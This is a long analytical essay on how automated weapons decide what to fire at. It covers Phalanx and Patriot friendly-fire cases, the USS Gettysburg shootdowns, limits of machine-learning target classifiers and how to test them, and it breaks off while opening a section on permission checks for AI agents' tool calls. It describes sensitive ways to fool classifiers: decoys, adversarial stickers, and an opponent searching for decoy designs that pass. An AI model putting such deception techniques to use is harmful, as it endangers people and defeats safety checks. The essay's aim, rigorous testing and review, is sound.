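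The usual explanation is that the Phalanx hit a target drone and then fired at it again as it fell, because the wreck still counted as a threat. The second burst hit the Iwo Jima's bridge. No official investigation report appears to be public. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *U.S. Navy Surface Ship Accidents Since World War II Resulting in Fatalities* does not mention Kirtley's death, though it includes a steam accident that killed ten of the Iwo Jima's crew a year later. Later accounts often misdate the shooting to 13 October.

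If the usual explanation is right, the profile was partly at fault. A wreck falling towards the ship can still be fast enough and on a close enough path to match it. A stricter rule could make the gun stop firing once a target starts to fall out of control, but designers might hesitate to adopt one because wreckage can still kill people, as it did in a similar exercise. In February 1983 the Phalanx on USS Antrim destroyed its intended target, a drone, at close range. The debris bounced off the sea and hit the ship, starting a fire and killing a civilian instructor.

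Narrowing the profile to ignore falling objects would therefore reduce one danger and increase another. Keeping other ships out of the line of fire would have protected the Iwo Jima without that trade-off. That was the exercise planners' job, because what lies behind a target cannot be determined from the target's motion.

### Land-based guns near civilians

The US Army asked for a land-based version of the naval gun in 2004 to protect bases in Iraq from rockets and mortars, and the first guns arrived in 2005. US forces also used them during the withdrawal from Afghanistan in 2021. The land version, called Centurion C-RAM, attacks only incoming projectiles, while the naval gun can also fire at fast boats. Boulanin and Verbruggen think the main reason for this difference is the higher risk of hitting the wrong thing on land.

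Once a mortar bomb leaves the tube, only gravity and air resistance act on it, so it travels along a curve that an aircraft is very unlikely to follow. A target class defined by this curve would exclude almost all civilian air traffic, but it would also miss a drone that flies level under its own power. If an army widens the class to include drones, civilian aircraft lose much of the protection that the curve provided.

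Even a perfect profile does not determine where the bullets land. A two-second burst contains up to 150 rounds, and most of them may miss. The naval gun fires solid metal penetrators, which are less dangerous when they fall into an empty sea. The land version uses explosive rounds that destroy themselves in the air, but the fragments still fall, and the bases it protects may be in or near cities. A reviewer therefore has to assess the ground under the line of fire separately from the chance of a false match.

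Aircraft are also harder to keep away from a land-based weapon than from a warship far out at sea, where the sky is often empty. On 10 February 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration suddenly banned low-altitude civilian flights around El Paso, Texas, which effectively closed the city's international airport for several hours. It reportedly did so because US border officers had used an experimental military laser against drones without coordinating with the aviation authorities. The laser is a different kind of weapon from the Phalanx, and nothing suggests that it fired by itself, but the closure shows how disruptive it can be to clear the sky at short notice.

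### What the service record can show

Many navies have used the Phalanx since it entered service in 1980, and only a handful of accidents are publicly known. In another, in 1994, the Phalanx on USS Lake Erie fired two rounds while the ship was docked at Pearl Harbor, because sailors testing the firing circuit did not know there was ammunition in the mechanism. No target profile can prevent an accident like this, because it had nothing to do with targets.

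The small number of accidents in more than four decades is limited reassurance, because years in service are a poor measure of how often an accident was possible. The gun can make an automatic false engagement only while it is in automatic mode and something nearby resembles a missile. Missouri's guns were on standby in a war zone until a missile was in the air, and the Stark's stayed on standby throughout an attack. If this is typical, the guns spend most of their service unable to fire by themselves.

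Outsiders cannot tell how often Phalanx makes false engagements in automatic mode, because navies do not publish how many hours it spends in that mode. If the Jarrett incident was the only one, and all the world's Phalanxes have spent a total of 100,000 hours in automatic mode, the rate is one per 100,000 hours. If they have spent only 1,000 hours, the rate is a hundred times higher. Because both estimates rest on a single event, the true rate could also be almost five times either figure.

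The exercise accidents are difficult to interpret because the accident rate per hour is probably higher in an exercise than on an ordinary patrol. Crews deliberately bring a target into range of a loaded gun, often with a friendly aircraft or ship nearby. But a real attack on a group of ships may look more like an exercise than a patrol, with aircraft, chaff and wreckage in the air together, as there were when the Jarrett's gun fired at the wrong thing.

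Successful engagements are rare too. On 30 January 2024 the Phalanx on the destroyer USS Gravely shot down an anti-ship cruise missile that the Houthi movement had fired from Yemen towards the Red Sea. It was the first Houthi missile shot down by a Phalanx. The missile had come within a mile of the ship, and at 600 mph it would have arrived about six seconds later. This is good evidence that the gun can stop a real missile in time, but it does not help to estimate how often the gun would fire at a friendly aircraft.

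A navy has better evidence than the public, because newer versions of the gun record data from each engagement. A reviewer should ask for the total hours in automatic mode, broken down by how much friendly traffic was nearby, and for every case in which the gun tracked a friendly object, even if it did not fire. If the gun often tracks friendly aircraft and operators stop it each time, the low number of accidents is mostly due to the operators and does not support using the gun in automatic mode where nobody has time to intervene.

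## Setting the class boundary: when missile defences shot down friendly aircraft

The Patriot missile batteries that the US Army took to Iraq in 2003 had a narrow target class: ballistic missiles and, in self-defence, anti-radiation missiles. The Defense Science Board noted that the batteries had no assigned role in air defence. In the first two weeks of the war, they still shot down two friendly jets and killed three people, because operators and software misidentified each jet as a missile.

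One remedy is to narrow the target profile until it excludes friendly aircraft. The investigations of the two Patriot cases and of a similar case in the Red Sea in 2024 give some idea of when that would have worked.

### The Tornado taken for an anti-radiation missile

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, two Royal Air Force Tornado bombers were returning to their base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, describes what happened to the second aircraft.

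The Tornado had just begun its descent when a Patriot battery detected it. The battery's crew were watching for ballistic missiles, but their screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. Their missile hit the Tornado at almost 18,000 feet and killed both men aboard.

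The Patriot's computer identified hostile missiles by their flight path and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The Tornado fit this profile in both its flight path and its lack of an IFF reply, for different reasons.

The bomber's flight path as it descended to land matched the criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which were broad because they covered many such missiles from around the world. The British board thought the criteria should have been "much tauter, based on the known threat from Iraq".

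The Tornado's IFF was not responding because of a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. Ground crew had tested the equipment before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches at the right times, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any challenge during the mission. A reply in Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, would have prevented the attack. Coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, which is simpler and unencrypted, but nobody had loaded its codes into the battery's equipment. Loading them might not have saved the Tornado, since a power failure could have disabled both modes.

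The battery also lacked its communications equipment, which was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The board thought a crew with a fuller picture of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

The crew had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had focused on generic threats and covered little about Iraq's weapons or how to spot false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The board also criticised the rules of engagement, which let the crew fire on a friendly aircraft in self-defence once the computer had misclassified it.

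US Central Command instead blamed the failed transponder and found that the missile crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004). Both explanations can be right, because the aircraft had to meet the flight-path criteria and also fail to answer the IFF signal. But some aircraft will always have a broken IFF, and their aircrews may not know it. Flight-path criteria that excluded a descending bomber would have protected the Tornado whether or not its IFF worked.

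Tighter criteria would therefore probably have saved this aircraft, though the summary gives no speeds or angles to check the Tornado's flight against them. In hindsight, they would also have let no anti-radiation missiles through. According to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004), Iraq fired none at coalition ground systems during the war, and its air force never joined the fighting. Planners could not have been sure of that on the third day. But most anti-radiation missiles are launched from aircraft, so a battery crew with a good view of the airspace could at least have questioned where this apparent missile had come from.

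### The F/A-18 taken for a ballistic missile

On 2 April 2003, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their aircraft carrier from near Karbala in central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) draws on a Central Command summary of what followed:

1. A Patriot battery identified one of the jets as an Iraqi missile and told the air-defence command centre.
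2. The command centre also designated the jet's path as a missile track.
3. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, detected the jet and made the same mistake. It concluded that the missile was heading for itself and the unit it was defending.
4. The command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

The matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile", when they were all detecting the same aircraft. The reports' agreement was weak evidence because the command centre already had the first battery's report, and anything about the jet's track that led one Patriot to misclassify it could also mislead another.

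It is much harder to say whether tighter criteria would have saved this jet. A ballistic missile normally falls along a steep curve, far faster than an F/A-18 flies home, so either the criteria were loose enough to include an aircraft or the system had the wrong speed or path for it. Tighter criteria would help in the first case but might do nothing in the second, because incorrect data can match even a tight profile. The Central Command summary did not explain how the operators mistook a plane for a faster missile. Tighter criteria would also have risked missing a real attack, since Iraq was firing ballistic missiles.

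### The Defense Science Board's explanation

The board spent almost a year studying the Patriot's performance and published a summary in January 2005. It judged the missile defence a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and intercepted eight and probably the ninth. The board said there was often too little data to establish exactly what caused the friendly-fire incidents, including the F-16's attack on a Patriot battery, but it identified three shortfalls.

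Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the board was "puzzled" that this had never led to a robust fix. Air-defence systems also shared too little information, which could leave a battery isolated. Finally, the Patriot's largely automatic operation did not suit the war. Its designers had planned for heavy missile attacks, in which a crew has no time to question the software. In Iraq, those nine engagements took place among some 41,000 coalition flights, which the board described as a 4,000-to-1 ratio of friendly to enemy.

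Even a very low error rate can be too high when friendly flights far outnumber missiles. If each of about 60 Patriot units had observed every flight, they would have had about 2.5 million chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile, and two shootdowns would be less than one error per million chances. But there were only nine missiles to engage, so two of the eleven targets in the board's account were friendly aircraft.

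The same ratio shows how misleading the agreement over the F/A-18 was. Suppose there are 4,000 aircraft for every missile, and a station is 100 times as likely to report a missile when the object is a missile as when it is an aircraft. After one report, the odds are still 40 to 1 that the object is an aircraft. Two more independent reports would change the odds to 250 to 1 in favour of a missile, but if they only repeat the first one, the odds stay at 40 to 1 for an aircraft. The factor of 100 is invented, but any similar figure would also give a large difference.

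The board recommended fixing Mode 4, improving the exchange of information and giving operators more control, which would require new software, displays and training. It also called for extra protection such as safe return corridors. A corridor protects an aircraft by its location, even if its IFF has failed, but only if the battery's crew knows about the corridor. The Tornado had followed the published speeds and heights for returning to base, but whoever wrote those procedures had not considered where the Patriot batteries were.

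Unlike the British board, the American board did not recommend tighter missile criteria in its public summary, though it may have done so in its classified full report. It also expected that Patriots in future wars would have to fight missiles and aircraft at the same time. Once the target class includes enemy aircraft, no flight-path criterion can exclude friendly ones, so the battery depends on IFF and shared information to tell them apart.

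### USS Gettysburg and the returning jets

In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on two F/A-18s from the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman after the cruiser's crew mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles. The Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the Truman and its escorts in the Red Sea, where the Houthi movement in Yemen had tried to attack US Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023.

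The Navy released a heavily redacted 152-page investigation a year later. The timeline below combines accounts of it from Seck's *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* and WMRA's *Navy finds USS Truman's stint in Red Sea was marred* (2025). It was already 22 December local time when the ship fired.

| Time on 21 December (GMT) | Event |
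|---|---|
| About 5 pm | The Truman launches air strikes on Houthi targets |
| About 6 pm to just after 9 pm | Link 16, the network that shares positions between ships and aircraft, is down |
| During the evening | The Houthis respond sooner than expected with drones and missiles, and commanders reassign some strike jets to defend the ships |
| Shortly before 11.25 pm | The Gettysburg reduces its radar coverage while its helicopter lands |
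| 11.25 pm | The Gettysburg fires at an F/A-18 that is preparing to land. The two crew members eject before the missile hits |
| 92 seconds later | The Gettysburg fires at a second F/A-18. The missile passes one or two plane lengths behind it |
| Soon afterwards | The ship targets a third F/A-18, but someone aboard shouts "abort" |
| Until almost 11.30 pm | The officer monitoring the battle for the carrier group gives no order to cease fire |

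AP reported that the ship stopped the second missile shortly before impact, but the jet's crew said the missile's motor burned out before it flew past them and exploded in the water.

#### The identification failures

The Gettysburg's IFF had been failing for weeks. It sometimes displayed out-of-date replies, left out the newer encrypted replies (Mode 5), or failed to match replies with the tracks from another sensor network. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) cites one account of the investigation, according to which the ship's identification systems broke down 11 times a day on average.

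That figure is second-hand, but if it is right, an operator on a nine-hour watch would have seen about four failures. A reviewer would also need to know how long each failure lasted to work out how much of the time the ship was without IFF. If each lasted ten minutes, the systems would have been down for about 8% of the day, and if each lasted an hour, for 46%.

The operators on duty did not know that the IFF was faulty. According to The Washington Times (2025), they had taken over in a shift change while the jets were returning, and saw the jets as unknown contacts. The ship's team believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. A radar plane overhead could have helped, but it was having radar problems.

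#### The missed warnings

Several people had information that could have stopped the attack. At 11.25 pm the carrier group's legal officer noticed friendly markings on what the ship had identified as a missile. Someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored.

Before the investigation came out, Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three cruisers of this kind, gave a more detailed account in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. He wrote that one operator had received a valid Mode 5 reply from the jet, but the ship then reduced its radar coverage for the helicopter, and when the jet reappeared someone labelled it a missile. Another operator recognised the jet by its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the report got stuck in the computer. Someone on the carrier also said over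 the air-defence radio that the jet was friendly, but not forcefully enough.

Eyer blamed faulty command software for holding up some IFF replies, Link 16 position reports and identifications from radar emissions. If he is right, the same software could cause three checks that looked independent to fail together. Navy officials later confirmed that an IFF software problem affected ships across the fleet, and they put the cost of fixing the combat system's faults at more than $55 million.

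The investigation still held the captain responsible and called the decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". It also found that people across the carrier group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident", as quoted in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). The admiral in command should have stopped the second shot. According to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025), investigators also criticised the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. Poor preparation also contributed, because the Gettysburg had operated with the carrier group on only seven of the previous 45 days.

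#### A class defined by what it leaves out

Eyer described the rule for a group under attack as killing anything "not positively identified as friendly". That rule covers everything in the area that has not been identified as friendly, even though the crew may think of the target class as missiles. A single IFF failure therefore makes a friendly jet a target, even if it flies no differently.

The alternative is to require positive evidence that the object is a missile, such as a speed and height that a returning jet would not have. This might have saved the F/A-18s, because jets slow down a lot to land on a carrier. But the redactions make it hard for outsiders to judge how closely the jets' speed and height resembled a missile's when the ship fired.

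### What a tighter boundary costs

Tightening a profile removes some flight paths from it. The system then no longer fires at friendly aircraft on those paths, but it also lets enemy missiles on them through. Objects on other paths are unaffected, so the reviewer needs to estimate only what would fly on the removed paths.

Let f be the expected number of friendly aircraft on those paths that the system would otherwise attack, and m the expected number of enemy missiles. Let L_f be the lives lost when the system shoots down an aircraft, and L_m the lives lost when a missile gets through. If the system destroys everything it fires at, tightening saves lives when

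f × L_f > m × L_m

For anti-radiation missiles in Iraq, m turned out to be zero, so tightening the class would have been worthwhile if it had spared even one friendly aircraft. For a ship in the Red Sea, a missed missile could kill far more people than the loss of a jet. The attack on USS Stark in 1987 killed 37 sailors, while an F/A-18F carries two people. If a missile that gets through kills 37, tightening the class saves more lives than it loses only when it protects at least 19 jets for every missile it lets in.

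Which profile is better can depend on how reliable IFF is, because f includes only aircraft that fail to identify themselves. Suppose 4,000 friendly aircraft fly the removed paths for every missile that does. If IFF fails on one aircraft in 1,000, four are at risk for each missile, and the broader profile saves more lives. At one in 100, 40 are at risk, and the tighter profile is better. A ship whose IFF keeps breaking down should therefore be more cautious about firing whenever the IFF is down, which is possible only if the crew know it is down.

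This calculation leaves out the loss of the ship or aircraft, and a second layer of defence that might stop the missile. It also treats m as fixed, but an enemy who learns where the boundary lies can choose missiles that fly outside it, and may acquire new ones that nobody expected. One advantage of the Patriot's worldwide criteria was that they did not require knowing exactly which missiles Iraq owned. The British board's narrower criteria would have needed good intelligence, and someone to update them for each war.

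Another way to make a system stricter is to require an object to match the target class for longer before the system fires. The British board thought a delay would probably have saved the Tornado. But waiting leaves less time to intercept a real missile. A Patriot crew with a minute to decide has time for some delay, whereas a close-in gun with only a few seconds of useful fire has almost none.

### Whether human pilots do better

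People also shoot down friendly aircraft when no missile battery's software has misled them. On 2 March 2026, local time, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait during the war with Iran, and all six crew members ejected safely. US Central Command's statement *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed Kuwaiti air defences and said the cause was under investigation.

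Two days later the Wall Street Journal attributed all three losses to one Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot who had fired three missiles. Ukrainska Pravda's *Kuwaiti pilot accidentally downs three US F-15s over Kuwait* (2026) summarises that report. A source told the Journal that Iranian drones had just entered Kuwaiti airspace. One had killed six US service members, and Kuwaiti officials were on edge. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) notes that Air & Space Forces Magazine published a similar account from people familiar with the matter. The War Zone found the damage to one F-15E consistent with a small air-to-air missile but could not confirm the story. Janes, a defence intelligence company, called the single-fighter claim uncorroborated.

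In another case, on 4 December 2026, a US F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (Slayton, 2026) reports that Central Command's preliminary assessment blamed "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". It is unclear whether anything hit the jet.

These cases are a good reason not to assume that a human would have identified the Tornado correctly. If the reports about Kuwait are right, one person made the same mistake three times, so people can repeat errors as software does. But the cases do not show that people and automated classifiers are equally reliable. Comparing them would also require knowing how many friendly aircraft each encountered and correctly left alone. Human error does not justify an overly broad target profile either. The Patriot crew was responding to a label that the computer had produced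 from criteria someone could have tightened before the war.

People took part in the decision to fire in all three investigated cases. The Patriot crew launched the missile at the Tornado, a command centre ordered the attack on the Navy jet near Karbala, and the Gettysburg's captain decided to engage. The cases are therefore better evidence about classification and how people respond to it than about full autonomy. A system set to fire at every match would also have attacked the Tornado, since the aircraft met all the criteria. On the Gettysburg, the third jet survived only because a person shouted "abort".

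## Testing the match against decoys and unfamiliar objects

The Patriot's missile criteria were too broad in 2003, but they were rules that engineers could read and tighten. A model that learns to recognise tanks from images has no such rules. A training program adjusts millions of numbers inside the model until its answers mostly agree with the labels on thousands of pictures. The model still has a target profile, because some images lead to an attack and others do not, but nobody can write down where the boundary lies, so a reviewer can find out what matches only by testing.

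Bode and Watts want states to ban machine learning in the targeting functions of loitering munitions, partly because they think it may make individual attacks harder to predict and explain. A trained model that nobody updates gives the same answer whenever it receives the same image, but no two battlefield images are identical. Confidence in a learned profile therefore depends on how closely the tests resemble what the munition will encounter.

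### What the model learns from the pictures

A model can learn to use anything in the training images that correlates with the label, including the ground around the vehicle. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) tested this on MSTAR, a standard set of radar images of ten military vehicles, by blacking out the middle of each image and training and testing a network on the thin frame of ground that was left. The network identified the right vehicle 73% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. A network that used the whole images scored 99%, but that figure alone does not show how much it relied on the vehicles.

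The ground is a useful clue only while the landscape stays the same. Shaya also used ATRNet-STAR, a newer set of radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle. The networks trained on images from two simple landscapes, sandstone and bare soil, and the tests used factory, urban and woodland sites:

| What the network saw | Accuracy in the training landscapes | Accuracy in new landscapes |
|---|---|---|
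| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Vehicle and a little ground | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Ground only | 75.6% | 6.9% |

Guessing would give 2.5% accuracy. Removing most of the ground from the images raised accuracy in the new landscapes by eight points, so the ground had been causing some of the errors. But accuracy was still far below the 94.7% from the training landscapes, so cropping the images does not solve the problem. Using a network already trained on about 180,000 other radar images did not solve it either, since that network scored 16.8% on whole images.

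These figures do not translate directly into a false target attack rate, because mistaking one car for another would not make a munition that attacks only tanks strike either one. They do show that a score from one landscape can be a poor predictor of performance in another. CEPA expects autonomous targeting to stay limited to targets with plenty of reliable training data. Judging by Shaya's evidence, the data also have to come from places like the one where the munition will fly.

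### Objects that are not on the list

A *closed-set* classifier can assign only the labels it has learned. If its labels are "tank", "personnel carrier" and "howitzer", it has to assign one of those three to a combine harvester.

It may also do so with high confidence. Image classifiers typically give each label a score z and convert the scores into percentages:

p(label) = e^z for that label / sum of e^z for all labels

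Suppose a real tank scores 15, 11 and 10 for the three labels. The harvester does not look much like any of them and scores 5, 1 and 0. The formula gives "tank" about 98% in both cases because it uses only the differences between the scores. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026) explain in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* that the percentage shows which label fits best, even if none fits well.

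A better model does not necessarily make this error less often. Chen and colleagues trained classifiers on photographs of 50 types of aircraft and tested them with 50 other types. When they replaced an older image model with a stronger one, the classifier correctly identified and accepted 50% of the known aircraft, up from 10%. But it also accepted as known 87% of the unknown aircraft that it labelled with at least 90% confidence, up from 48%.

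Gaps in a library can have a similar effect. In another of Shaya's experiments, a network was trained on steep-angle images of 30 vehicle types, but only on shallow-angle images of ten others. When tested on steep-angle images of those ten, it labeled 9% correctly and mislabeled 89.5% as one of the other 30 types. A network trained without steep-angle images of any vehicle did better, at 22%, so adding them for most vehicles had made the results worse for the rest.

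A short list of labels can also make a system look better than it is. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (Tsourveloudis, 2026) tested models that search aerial images for any category a user names. With 80 categories, the best model had a false positive rate of 69%. Cutting the list to about three categories improved performance fifteenfold, because the model had fewer wrong answers to choose from. But a munition whose list omits "lorry" will still encounter lorries, and any label it gives them will be wrong.

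### Answering "unknown" or holding fire

Designers have two main remedies. *Selective classification* lets the system abstain when its confidence is below a set level. *Open-set recognition* lets it label an object "unknown" when the object does not resemble anything it has learned. A munition should hold fire in either case.

Two numbers describe the trade-off in selective classification. *Coverage* is the share of cases in which the system gives an answer, and *selective risk* is the share of those answers that are wrong. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, measured both on 10,000 small photographs of ten familiar kinds of object:

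| | Images | Wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 10,000 | 708 | 7.1% |
| Images the system accepted | 8,482 | 174 | 2.1% |
| Images it declined to answer | 1,518 | 534 | 35% |

Abstaining on 15% of the images cut the error rate by more than two-thirds, but it also discarded 984 correct answers. For a munition, these would be real targets it ignored or lookalikes it would have rejected anyway.

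Every photograph in that test belonged to one of the ten kinds. If testers added 1,000 images of unfamiliar objects and the system accepted 400 of them, it would make 574 errors in 8,882 accepted images. The error rate would triple to 6.5% with the same system and threshold. A confidence threshold would not reject the harvester either, because the classifier labels it a tank with 98% confidence.

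An open-set method therefore needs evidence beyond the labels' relative scores. Chen and colleagues propose checking whether the object is close enough to the training examples of the class the classifier suggests, and closer to them than to examples of other classes. Their method combines these checks with a measure of how well the object fits the known classes as a whole.

On the aircraft photographs, a plain confidence threshold accepted 87% of the high-confidence unknowns and rejected 48% of the known aircraft. The new method accepted only 7% of those unknowns but rejected 70% of the known aircraft. Part of the improvement came from being stricter. When the researchers tightened the plain threshold until it also rejected 70% of the known aircraft, it accepted 33% of the high-confidence unknowns, still far more than the new method did. But users of a munition that ignored 70% of its real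 targets would be under pressure to loosen the threshold.

### Results on radar and aerial images

Researchers often measure open-set recognition by *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen unknown object gets a higher "unfamiliar" score than a randomly chosen known one. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, trained classifiers on two of three ship types in each of two sets of satellite radar images and tested whether they could recognise the third type as unknown. The best AUROC for unknown tankers was 88% in the first set and 58% in the second. For unknown cargo ships, it was 63% in the first and 58% in the second. These are the best results from six models and several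 scoring methods, so a developer who had to choose one combination in advance would probably do worse.

Classifiers that named familiar ships accurately did not reliably recognise unfamiliar ones. When cargo ships were left out of training in the first set, the best classifier named the other two types correctly 97% of the time, but no method scored above 63% at recognising cargo ships as unknown. *RSAJEV* (2026) reports the opposite pattern in one test on aerial scenes, where a system separated familiar from unfamiliar classes with an AUROC of 91% but named the familiar ones correctly only 27% of the time.

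The test closest to a weapon reviewer's problem comes from Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025), in *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*. Two of the three work at the US Air Force Research Laboratory. They divided a set of radar images of vehicles into three groups:

- ten target types, which the system had to name
- three types of lookalike that the system saw in training and learned to reject
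- other lookalikes that it saw only in the final test

The system combined 25 networks, trained on simulated images and 250 real ones. The AUROC was 95%, and the system named 92% of the targets correctly when it did not have to reject anything. But when it used a single threshold to separate targets from lookalikes, overall accuracy was only 74% to 76%. Much of the loss came from lookalikes that the system accepted as targets, mostly as two of the ten types.

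A high AUROC can hide a high false acceptance rate at the threshold a munition would use. A reviewer should ask for the rate at that threshold, separately for each target type.

The reviewer should also ask how much of the training data was simulated. A single network trained only on simulated images had an overall accuracy of 41%, compared with 71% for one also trained on the 250 real images.

### Visual decoys and altered surfaces

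Visual decoys are common in the war in Ukraine. Russia uses inflatable tanks, aircraft and air-defence systems, some of them from China, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Chinese Inflatable Mock-Ups of Military Equipment to Distract Ukrainian Strikes* (2026). Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance (Video)* describes dummy weapons that Russian forces left in plain view near real equipment they had hidden much better. Miller's *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones* (2026) reports that Russia has also put mannequins in trenches.

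There is much less evidence that these decoys fool autonomous weapons. In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (2026), Maurin, a veteran of the fighting at Pokrovsk who now runs a decoy company, writes that the effect on automated classifiers is "my proposal, not an observed result". Maurin also expects that a decoy may work when new but fail once a classifier has trained on confirmed examples. But retraining changes the target profile, so the reviewer's earlier test results may no longer apply.

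Decoys are also cheap. Maurin notes that Russian decoy drones, which imitate the radar signature of armed ones, cost less than $10,000 each, while a Western interceptor missile costs between several hundred thousand and several million dollars.

Another kind of deception alters the surface of a real object so that a classifier mislabels it. In a 2018 study, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign. A classifier labelled it as a different sign in about 85% of video frames filmed from a moving car. The same year, Athalye and colleagues made a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled as a rifle from most angles. People could still recognize both objects. These experiments show that such deception is possible, but they did not involve weapons or overhead sensors, so they do not show how well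 it would work against a munition.

The harm depends on what the opponent does with the deception:

| Deception | Likely result | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|
| An inflatable tank in an empty field | The munition is wasted | The attacker |
| A surface that hides a real tank from the classifier | The munition misses its target and keeps searching | The attacker, and anyone near the next false match |
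| An inflatable tank beside a house | The munition explodes near the house | The residents |
| A surface that makes a civilian lorry match "tank" | The munition attacks the lorry | The people in the lorry |

The Ukrainian reports describe attempts to use decoys to waste munitions or draw attention away from real equipment. A test that counts only how many decoys the munition attacks would give the same result for a decoy in a field as for one beside a house. Reviewers should record what was near each decoy and test separately whether an opponent could make a protected object match the target class.

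### A test procedure

A reviewer can turn these findings into a sequence of tests:

1. **Unfamiliar lookalikes.** Testers should keep whole types of vehicle out of training. If they only hold back some images at random, the model will already have seen almost identical pictures of the same vehicles. They should then repeat the test with different types left out, because the ship results varied so much from one type to another.
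2. **New conditions.** The tests should include landscapes, weather and viewing angles that the training images did not cover. In Shaya's tests, average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. A munition can usually calculate its own viewing angle, so designers can make it hold fire when the gap is too large.
3. **Informed opponents.** A separate team should get the model and its threshold, and try to fool it. Secrecy is weak protection because an enemy may recover an unexploded munition. The team should record how many attempts each success took.
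4. **A final test with fixed settings.** Developers should not change the model or the threshold after seeing the results. If they do, they need new test objects.

### What 300 trials without a failure can show

Suppose the munition encounters 300 lookalikes in the final test and rejects all of them. The 95% limit on p, its true chance of accepting a lookalike, works like the earlier limit on α. It is the value that makes a perfect score only 5% likely:

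(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

A munition that passes all 300 trials could still have a failure rate of about 1%. When there are no failures, dividing three by the number of trials gives the approximate upper limit on the failure rate, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. One failure in 300 trials raises that limit to about 1.6%.

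Whether 1% is good enough depends on how common lookalikes are where the munition will fly. In the search model, one lookalike per 10 km² gives an α of 0.001 and a 3% chance of a false engagement over 50 km². With ten lookalikes per km², as there might be near a town, α is 0.1 and the chance is 84%.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Three hundred images of ten tractors are not 300 independent trials, because a model that rejects a tractor in one image will probably reject it in the others. In the extreme case where all the images of each tractor give the same result, the test amounts to ten trials, and the upper limit is 26%.

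The calculation also assumes that the developer tested only one system. A developer who tries many thresholds and reports the best one may have been lucky. Gogulapati compared 315 combinations of method, threshold and sample size, and corrected for this by requiring much stronger evidence for each. With the same correction, 300 trials without a failure would support an upper limit of about 2.9% on the failure rate.

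Even a perfectly designed test of this kind does not cover an opponent who adapts. The 1% limit applies to lookalikes from the same population as those in the test, but an opponent can search for decoys that work. If the munition would accept 1% of possible decoy designs, an opponent who tries 300 of them at random has a 95% chance of finding one that works. The opponent can then copy that design, and the munition may accept nearly every decoy it encounters.

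More random trials cannot fix this, because even a very rare weakness is enough if the opponent can find it. The informed team's results are more relevant. The team can prove that a weakness exists by finding one, but if it fails, that shows only that it did not find one with the time and attempts it had. Failure after 20 designs is much weaker evidence than failure after 20,000, so the reviewer should ask how many designs the team tried.

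## Writing and enforcing a narrow permission for an AI agent

A munition has to identify objects from noisy measurements, so its reviewer needs hundreds of trials to learn how often it errs. An AI agent instead acts by sending a request that names the operation and its details in a fixed format, which a program can check against a written rule with the same result every time. But someone still has to write a rule that fits the task, and the rule can refer only to what the request contains.

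### From the model's request to the action

A language model by itself only produces text. To act, it writes a *tool call*, a short piece of structured text that gives the name of a tool and the values to use, known as *arguments*. An ordinary program then runs the tool. With a permission check added, the process works like this:

1. The model reads the user's request and any results so far.
2. It writes a tool call, such as `search_email(subject="Invoice 4471")`.
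3. The check compares the call with the current rules.
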